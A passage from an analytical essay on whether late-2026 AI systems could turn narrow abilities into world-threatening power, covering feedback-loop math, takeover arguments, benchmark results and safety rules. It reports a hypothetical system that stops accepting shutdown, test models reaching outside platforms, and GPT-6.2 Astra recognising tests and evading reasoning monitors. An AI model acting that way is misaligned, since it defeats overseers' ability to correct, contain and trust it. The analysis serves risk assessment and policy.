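| Sotala, decisive advantage | Whatever combination is enough for world domination | Nothing outside that combination |
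| Critch and Krueger | Possibly one ability, such as fast copying | An effect as large as humanity's that nobody can stop |
| Carlsmith | Some set of tasks that give power | Planning, and an understanding of power |

Carlsmith does not claim that every system meeting his conditions is dangerous. He deliberately includes some that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

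His account seems the most useful for judging conversion, because it shows where some generality is still necessary. A system can be bad at most things and still be dangerous, but to convert its advantage deliberately, it needs a fairly broad picture of the world so that it can tell what it lacks and where to get it. An AGI threat requires that picture, either in the system itself or in whatever coordinates it, because its opponents will keep changing the kind of problem it has to solve. Fast copying and biological weapons don't require it, so they mostly belong under catastrophe without generality.

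### When improvements lead to further improvements

Conversion through AI research can feed on itself. Suppose that a system makes an improvement of size 1, that this helps it make another improvement *r* times as large, and that each later improvement is again *r* times the one before. The total, *S*, is

$$S = 1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the 1 is *r* times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + *rS*. When *r* is below 1, this gives

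$$S = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, the improvements add up to 2, and if *r* is 0.9, they add up to 10. This is the same sum that turned a hundred cases of a disease into a thousand. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit:

| *r* | Total after 10 improvements | Total after 50 improvements | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | None |
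| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | None |

When *r* is near 1, small errors in estimating it greatly change the total. If researchers estimated *r* at 0.9 and could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the total might be anywhere from 5 to unlimited. So a feedback loop by itself is poor evidence of an explosion. Grace makes this point with technology in general, which has long helped people improve technology.

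The formula also leaves out time. With *r* at 1.1, fifty improvements together produce more than a thousand times the original gain, but they take fifty years if each takes a year and less than a year if each takes a week. Over fifty years, people could pass several rounds of legislation in response.

*r* can also change from one step to the next. Suppose it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 at each step because the easy improvements come first. The improvements grow for a while, then shrink, and their total levels off at about 8.4 times the first improvement. Someone who measured *r* only at the beginning would have predicted an explosion. Carlsmith rightly says that anyone who expects feedback to explode rather than fade has to justify that expectation. *r* could instead rise as AI systems take over work that used to slow progress.

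Feedback can speed up progress a lot even when *r* is well below 1, because people keep making improvements too. If each human improvement eventually leads to a total of 1/(1 − *r*) improvements, then *r* = 0.5 doubles the pace of progress for as long as people keep working.

### Do the important tasks resist improvement?

Benthall, who had earlier argued that organisations are already smarter than any person, concludes that an intelligence explosion is very unlikely. He starts from Bostrom's own model, in which the rate of improvement is the effort that goes into improving the system divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement:

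$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is effort and *R* is recalcitrance. If a more intelligent system puts more effort into improving itself while *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall asks what happens if *R* also rises with intelligence because each discovery is harder to find than the last.

For example, let the effort be 2*I* + 1. With recalcitrance fixed at 2, a system at intelligence 1 improves by 1.5 units a year, a system at 10 improves by 10.5, and a system at 100 improves by 100.5. Now let recalcitrance be *I* + 1, which also starts at 2. The yearly improvements are then 1.5, 1.91 and 1.99, and they never reach 2, so growth is close to a straight line.

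A straight line still goes up forever, so even in this case the system could pass people eventually. But they would see it coming.

Benthall then looks for a task that really does resist improvement, and chooses prediction, since hacking and manipulation both depend on predicting how a network or a person will react. He models a predictor that starts with some beliefs about which explanations are likely and updates them correctly as evidence comes in. It could improve in four ways:

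- It can calculate more accurately, but nothing is more accurate than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It can get better data, which has no known limit but requires dealing with the outside world.

He concludes that a system can't get very far by rewriting itself, and that policy should concentrate on who can collect and store data. He admits that none of this is decisive.

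Benthall's argument is convincing about an isolated system that edits its own code. It is much weaker against a system that converts a narrow advantage into a broad one, because money, persuasion and hacking could bring it the hardware and data he says it needs. His limits may also be far above human ability. Perfect play is a hard limit in chess, and engines became unbeatable for humans without reaching it. Still, he identifies the right place to put obstacles, because a system that can't get more computers or data will find it much harder to become better at everything else.

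### People with machines

Grace doubts that even a large advantage in intelligence would be enough, partly because she thinks human power is mostly collective. She also argues that people will have better machines by the time they face such a system. For example, an AI system that made pictures on its own initiative would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who used AI art software. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as independent systems, those systems may never be very far ahead.

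An independent system would keep some advantages over a person with a tool. It could choose every detail of a job with the final goal in mind, and it would not lose time to exchanges between person and tool. Grace thinks this lost time matters mostly in quick, small tasks. For example, being good at mental arithmetic may help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it helps less with choosing a mortgage, because anyone can use a calculator for that.

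A commenter replied that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together should beat a person with one AI system, and that humans would be a "third wheel" in improving AI. That seems likely where the human mostly causes delay, but less clear where the human contributes something else, such as the legal right to sign a contract or the other party's trust.

Trust may matter quite a lot. Grace expects employers to prefer a slightly worse combination of people and simple tools if they can't tell what an independent system will do. But Carlsmith's thought experiment makes this seem less certain. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people and will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. Everyone knows that the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance. Even so, if a pandemic started, it seems very likely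 that someone would ask them for a vaccine, and that a losing candidate would ask for their help.

Grace also looks at how much intelligence helps people. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, but that advantage doesn't bring political power. In some tasks there is little room to do better than people already do. For example, no player can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses. In other tasks, AIs on opposing sides may offset each other's advantage, as when a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

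This is good evidence against the idea that being a bit cleverer leads straight to power. It applies less well to machines, because a clever person can't run ten thousand copies of themselves overnight. Grace herself says that the outcome depends on the total amount of thinking AI systems do. She thinks that if all of them together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but if they matched a million human civilisations, they probably could. Her objection therefore suggests that turning a narrow advantage into a broad one is hard, but it doesn't show that no system could do it.

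### Abilities that arrive together

All four routes take time, which gives people a chance to block them. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares suggests that a system might not need them. He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that suddenly performs well far outside its training, and masters physics, biological engineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

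Soares uses human evolution as his model. Natural selection never favored people for building rockets, but the abilities that helped our ancestors survive were enough for a moon landing. Soares thinks this happened because people can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different problems, much as they can learn arithmetic by counting either apples or coins. A system that learned those lessons could apply them everywhere. He does not think it would have to improve itself repeatedly, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

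He expects no similar improvement in the system's goals. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still invented condoms. Similarly, a system trained to accept being switched off might do so in every test, but stop accepting it once it understood how much more it could achieve by staying on.

If Soares is right, evidence that a system is narrow goes out of date very quickly, and people might have no time to move the contest. But he says he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it, and his evidence is mostly a single case, human evolution, which may be a poor guide to machines that people design and watch. One commenter compared his reasoning to that of someone before the industrial revolution who predicts that, because matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, people who can harness vast amounts of energy will soon be able to create vast amounts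 of matter. The physics is correct, but creating matter takes so much energy that this didn't happen. Good thinking in science and in the pursuit of power may likewise have a common basis without arriving at the same time.

Soares also expects most of the warning evidence to be the kind people have already seen, so he thinks today's sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He finds this inconvenient, and it makes his prediction very hard to test. The uneven results that METR reported in 2026 don't look like every ability arriving suddenly at once, but we would also expect such results shortly before a sudden arrival, if one were coming.

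### AI research by AI in 2026

The evidence on feedback is easier to interpret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself and has commercial and safety reasons to care about the answer, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Still, a rise that large in six months is unlikely to be only a measurement artifact.

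Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still be far from making progress explosive. Suppose Claude did 26% of a project instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. The project would finish in 74% of the time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the parts that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads many experiments that nobody would have bothered to run otherwise.

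Anthropic also reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of progress. In the simple model above, a sustained doubling corresponds to *r* = 0.5, so the finding suggests that *r* is still below 0.5, as long as recent improvements have had time to take effect. Cunningham and colleagues similarly judged that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, which in this model means that *r* is below 1.

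Judgement, the models' weak point in METR's tests, may be limiting the feedback. If a person has to choose every experiment, running experiments faster mostly means more time spent waiting for that person to decide. But if models learn to choose well, that wait disappears, and *r* could rise quickly without any other change.

The feedback could matter even if *r* stayed below 1. At *r* = 0.9 it could not sustain itself, but research that would take people ten months on their own would take one. People would also have a tenth of the time to find out where a new system was weak and arrange a contest there.

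## Judging the AI systems of 2026 and choosing safeguards

KataGo, a Go engine, is easy to judge because it can do limited harm at most. It wins only at Go, and it can't learn anything new until its developers retrain it. People can close the program whenever they like, and winning gives it no means of stopping them. Anyone who loses can play again.

The leading general-purpose models are much harder to judge, partly because they change so often. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Outside researchers need months to test a model properly, so much of the best evidence concerns models from earlier in the year. A profile of their abilities has to combine results from several models, and possibly no single model has produced all of them.

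### Where the models win

The clearest win for the AI systems of 2026 is in mathematics. FrontierMath consists of original problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote its hardest group, Tier 4, to resemble short research projects. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when it appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The corrections make the two figures harder to compare, but they can't explain a rise this large. Hardly any mathematician could solve most of these problems alone, so the fair comparison is with a team of specialists. However, people had chosen every problem in advance and knew it had an answer.

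The models are also good at breaking into computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to taking it over. The steps build on one another and require more than one kind of hacking skill. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement may be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so it was easier to attack than a well-run bank's network would be.

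OpenAI's newest models have improved at a related task, exploiting flaws in web browsers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. GPT-6.2 Astra got the target to run code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which is about two months older. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

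The best evidence on how well AI systems deal with people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In its main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

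A conversation with a debater moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and a conversation with AI moved them 4.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

AI also outperformed people when real money was involved. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Participants who talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more than those who had discussed something else. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity, increased donations by less than 7 pence.

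### Where they fall short

Models that can do research-level mathematics often fail at office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested models on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the model has to claim back expenses through an old company website. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among untidy receipts, and check it against emails and a bank account. A new email changes the claim halfway through. The model also has to ask the user about inconsistent information.

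The tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. A model's partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, and its full completion score is the share of tasks in which it passes every checkpoint. The research institute Epoch AI uses full completion in its charts. When the test appeared in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

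Full completion is a strict standard. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently, it would complete only 25% of tasks. With a 99% chance, it would complete 76%. But the strict standard only partly explains the low score. A model that passed 55% of checkpoints at random would almost never complete a task, so Opus 4.8 must have done some tasks perfectly and others quite badly. The strict standard is often the right one, since an employee won't be reimbursed if their expense claim has the right receipts but the wrong bank account.

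The models clicked, typed and wrote code competently. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Yuan and colleagues found that the models spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. The models fully completed almost none of the longest tasks.

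Newer models do better, but it is hard to tell by how much. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from a company that helped build the test, lists Claude Opus 5 at both 44.33% and 31.43% full completion with the same settings, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev, a site that collects such results, warns that a revision in August changed the tasks and the grading. It also says that OpenAI reports results on only a subset of the tasks, and that Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a modified version. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, not the share of tasks it completes.

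The test doesn't have a proper human baseline either. Two people completed each task before it entered the collection, which shows that people can do the tasks but not how often a typical office worker would do one without a mistake.

Research is another weak point. In two case studies published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question, but the rejections fit METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

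The same model can also score very differently on two kinds of professional work. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% on scientific tasks that researchers drew from their own work, but no more than 15.8% on building financial models in spreadsheets. The spreadsheet tasks may be harder for people too, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much. But an employer who saw only the first score would probably overestimate the model's work on the company budget.

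### Two readings of the same results

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". It may mean that the models have a set of specialisms with gaps between them. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, points out that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but that this isn't true of current models. The Yale Review, which published the essay, gives an example from a mathematics test:

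- Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday.
- On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average.
- How many kiwis does he have?

The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like the size of the kiwis. Those models are now old, and the newest ones may not make the same mistake. But Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental.

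The other reading is that the models are general systems whose gaps are closing. OpenAI takes this view. According to Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, the company says that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the beginning of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, and models that leave more than half of their office tasks unfinished don't fit the definition very well. The speed at which particular gaps have narrowed is better evidence:

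| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, same set-up | 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Simulated network attack | 3 of 10, Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, newer version |
| Exploiting browser flaws | 31.5%, GPT-6 Astra | 53.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31–44%, Claude Opus 5 |

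A gap that closes on one test can reappear on a harder one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older version of OSWorld, whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes, but 20.6% on the longer tasks. The first score alone could have led someone to conclude that models could already use a computer about as well as people can.

The OSWorld 2.0 tasks are public, so part of the improvement may also come from developers training their models on similar tasks. Improvement after such training is weaker evidence of general intelligence than Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3's private puzzle games.

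### Toner's case that unevenness will last

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, gave four reasons in her October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, for her argument that people shouldn't count on the gaps in AI systems' abilities evening out soon.

*Some work is hard to check.* Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and much of programming. Nobody can check a business strategy this way, because the results take years to appear. A more everyday example from Toner is planning several children's summer holidays around camps, friends and reviews, which isn't intellectually demanding but has no obvious score.

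*Some knowledge is hard to give to a model.* Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste in all of a program's code, with a colleague who manages research grants. The colleague has to use several awkward websites and know which guidance is out of date and who to call when something doesn't work. A model that learned all this for one university would have to learn much of it again for the next.

Some work involves opponents. A system that reads the open web may come across instructions that someone planted to mislead it, and a military system's enemies have good reason to confuse it. A chemist's AI assistant doesn't face this problem, because nobody tries to trick it into ruining an experiment.

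*Some work is physical.* Toner's husband is a chemist who builds his own apparatus and tinkers with it until it works. When she last visited, the apparatus had a takeaway container taped to it. She doubts that an AI system without years of hands-on experience could give good advice about such equipment over a video call.

The results from 2026 support her first reason quite well. The models nearly perfected a mathematics test that a computer can mark, but failed at research that human experts had to judge. Her third reason has some support. According to Infobae, the GPT-6.2 models did worse in early tests than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, so a newer model isn't necessarily harder to trick. OpenAI then adjusted which requests the models refuse. Her second reason looks weaker than it did a year earlier, because the models are getting better at office tasks that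 require finding scattered information. These tests provide little evidence about physical work.

Toner says that AI could remain uneven in its abilities and still cause serious disruption in the short run and become better than people at most or all things in the long run. Her main point is that the order in which abilities arrive matters, because it affects who gains power and who can respond.

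The two readings are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. A model that can learn unfamiliar games has more than a stock of prepared skills. But its gaps may close within months where computers can mark the work, and perhaps only after many years where they can't. The leading models are probably best described as general to a limited and very uneven degree. Anyone who relies on a particular gap for protection needs to know how soon it might close.

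### Can people use the gaps?

Persuasion is the contest whose outcome is easiest to change, at least in an experiment. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI models wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, it only tied with the debaters who had practised against it. Much of its advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it fits into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

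A messaging company could therefore reduce AI's advantage by slowing it down, much as the exchange's five-second pause slowed high-speed traders during the Flash Crash. This works only where someone controls the platform and can recognise the AI. And even a slowed AI model could talk to a million people at once, which no human debater can do.

Time also helps people, because the effects of persuasion fade. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A voter who hears an AI model's arguments in January may have mostly forgotten them by a November election. But an employee who gives away a password after ten minutes of persuasion can't undo the damage by changing their mind later.

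In cybersecurity, people can make a model's attacks harder by improving their defences, and even the best model couldn't successfully attack a fully protected target. But few hospitals or small companies are fully protected, and a newly discovered flaw stays dangerous until the system's owner repairs it. A model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them will have plenty of easier targets.

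The weakness at long office tasks may protect people the most. A system that tried to take control by itself would have to manage long projects, notice when circumstances changed and correct its own mistakes while people worked against it. The models did these things badly on OSWorld 2.0. *The Shape of AI*, a post in the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, calls such weak points bottlenecks and observes that a system "is only as functional as its worst components". One failed step may be enough to make an otherwise excellent plan achieve nothing.

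Gaps in a model's abilities protect people better from a model that acts alone than from other people who use one, because a human partner can make up for the model's weaknesses. Toner expects teams of people and AI to stay important for quite a long time for this reason. Criminals can form such teams too. A skilled attacker can repeat the model's instructions and check its work, and so doesn't have to wait for it to become reliable.

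The models can convert their advantages to some extent. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a METR report suggests that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the company's rate of AI progress, though many uncertainties remain. Anthropic itself had earlier found no sustained doubling, and even a doubling would fall well short of self-sustaining feedback. People also still own the computers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems reached outside platforms in a series of incidents, and that OpenAI paused training its most capable systems and cut off their internet access before resuming.

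The test results may be misleading. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects those monitors to have little value soon in the situations where they matter most. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its apparent weaknesses may not be real. Nothing suggests that models failed their office tasks on purpose, but people who plan to rely on a weakness should also check for it in ordinary use.

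Whether people can recover from a loss depends on what the model damaged. A company can restore its files from a backup, but it can't undo the theft of its secrets, and a contagious disease would be far worse than either.

A leading model of late 2026 that acted alone would most likely do limited harm, because it handles long and changing tasks poorly and depends on computers that people can switch off. A skilled and hostile group might use such a model to help cause a catastrophe, through biology or an attack on essential services, and the model would not need general competence for this. There is no good evidence that any current model is an AGI threat. But this judgement relies partly on gaps in ability that have been narrowing within months, so it needs checking whenever a much stronger model appears.

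### Rules that turn on a dangerous ability

Developers and governments have to decide which systems their safeguards apply to. One approach is to look for a particular dangerous ability and ignore how much else the system can do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety rules, works this way. It tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level. Both GPT-6.2 models are also Critical in cybersecurity and reach the next level down, High, in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released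 OpenAI model to reach High in self-improvement as well.

The levels have practical consequences. OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests to the GPT-6.2 models. Infobae reports that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. This loss matters because people who look for flaws to repair them need the same abilities as people who want to exploit them.

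Anthropic deals with this problem by offering the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos. A hospital's security team might therefore get help that a stranger would not, if Anthropic can tell the two apart.

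Anthropic also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher level if it could help more capable groups make new weapons that might do far more damage than past catastrophes. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the higher threshold, although it accepted that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The difference between those two statements is narrow and depends on a judgement that outsiders can't easily check.

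Rules like these suit catastrophe without generality, because they can apply to a system that is dangerous in only one way. They also prevent some limited harm, such as ordinary hacking. However, they depend on someone listing the right abilities. Persuasion isn't one of the three that OpenAI tracks, even though AI models now beat professional persuaders at it. OpenAI's self-improvement level gives some warning of an AGI threat, since it concerns an ability that could produce many others. But a system could also become an AGI threat by combining abilities that each fall just below their own thresholds.

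These rules also bind only the companies that wrote them. OpenAI's framework doesn't cover another laboratory's narrow model for designing viruses, however dangerous that model is.

### Rules that turn on generality

The European Union's AI Act applies some rules to models because they are general. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of different tasks, and can be built into many other products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines use a rough test based on how much computing power was used to train the model and whether it can generate language, images or video. A model that passes this test but can only transcribe speech still doesn't count as general-purpose.

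The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. Companies that offer the most capable models have further duties, such as testing for serious risks, reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

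The Act thus uses generality to decide which models need close attention, but the testing concerns particular dangers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes at least some of the persuasion that OpenAI's framework leaves out.

This is a sensible way to watch for an AGI threat because the rules apply before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. But the definition misses narrow systems that could cause a catastrophe, such as specialised biology software, and it might miss a network of specialised systems. Other parts of the Act apply to narrow systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, where a lot of smaller-scale harm occurs.

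Aguirre proposes something much stricter. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality and high intelligence, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. His proposal has four parts:

1. Developers would measure and report the computing they use to train and run their models.
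2. Governments would set hard limits on that computing, and security features in AI chips would help to enforce them. Only a handful of companies make such chips, which makes enforcement more practical.
3. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems could qualify for protection from this liability.
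4. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed or released them, while weaker or more specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Aguirre wants AI research to continue, with developers building what he calls Tool AI, which could be extremely capable as long as it didn't combine all three properties. For example, a program that designs medicines could be highly intelligent without being general or acting on its own.

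Autonomy is probably the hardest property to define. A model that only answers questions has very little, but a user can add more with software that lets it use a computer and feeds each result back to it. A developer could then sell a model with the other two properties and leave customers to add autonomy, so the rule would have to count whatever autonomy users can easily add. Even then, officials would need to decide how much is "high". Leading models still can't reliably submit an expense claim, yet OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can attack well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

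Limits on computing avoid some of these arguments, because officials can measure computing more easily than intelligence. But if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, officials will have to lower the limits. The limits would also do little about narrow biology models, which need much less computing than a leading general model.

The rules catch different verdicts:

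| Rule | Limited harm | Catastrophe without generality | AGI threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity levels | Catches hacking, misses most other harm | Catches it if hacking is the cause | Catches only a system that is also skilled at hacking |
| Anthropic's chemical and biological levels | Mostly misses it | Catches it if such weapons are the cause | Mostly misses it |
| EU definition of a general-purpose model | Catches some of it, through documentation | Misses narrow systems | Catches a single general model, may miss a network |
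| Aguirre's proposal | Mostly misses it | Mostly misses it, except through the lighter rules | Catches it before anyone builds the system |

The choice between these rules depends partly on whether the gaps in the models' abilities will last. If they will, ability-based rules can provide most of the protection, and people should keep human staff in the jobs where the machines are weak. If the gaps are closing quickly, governments need to have limits on general systems ready before the last useful gap disappears, because passing a law takes longer than the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

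People can act before settling this disagreement by adopting rules of both kinds and setting an expiry date on any safeguard that relies on a weakness in the AI system. For example, a bank might let an AI model prepare payments because current models can't carry out a long fraud without making an obvious mistake. The bank should test whether each new model can do so, and have a plan for when one can.
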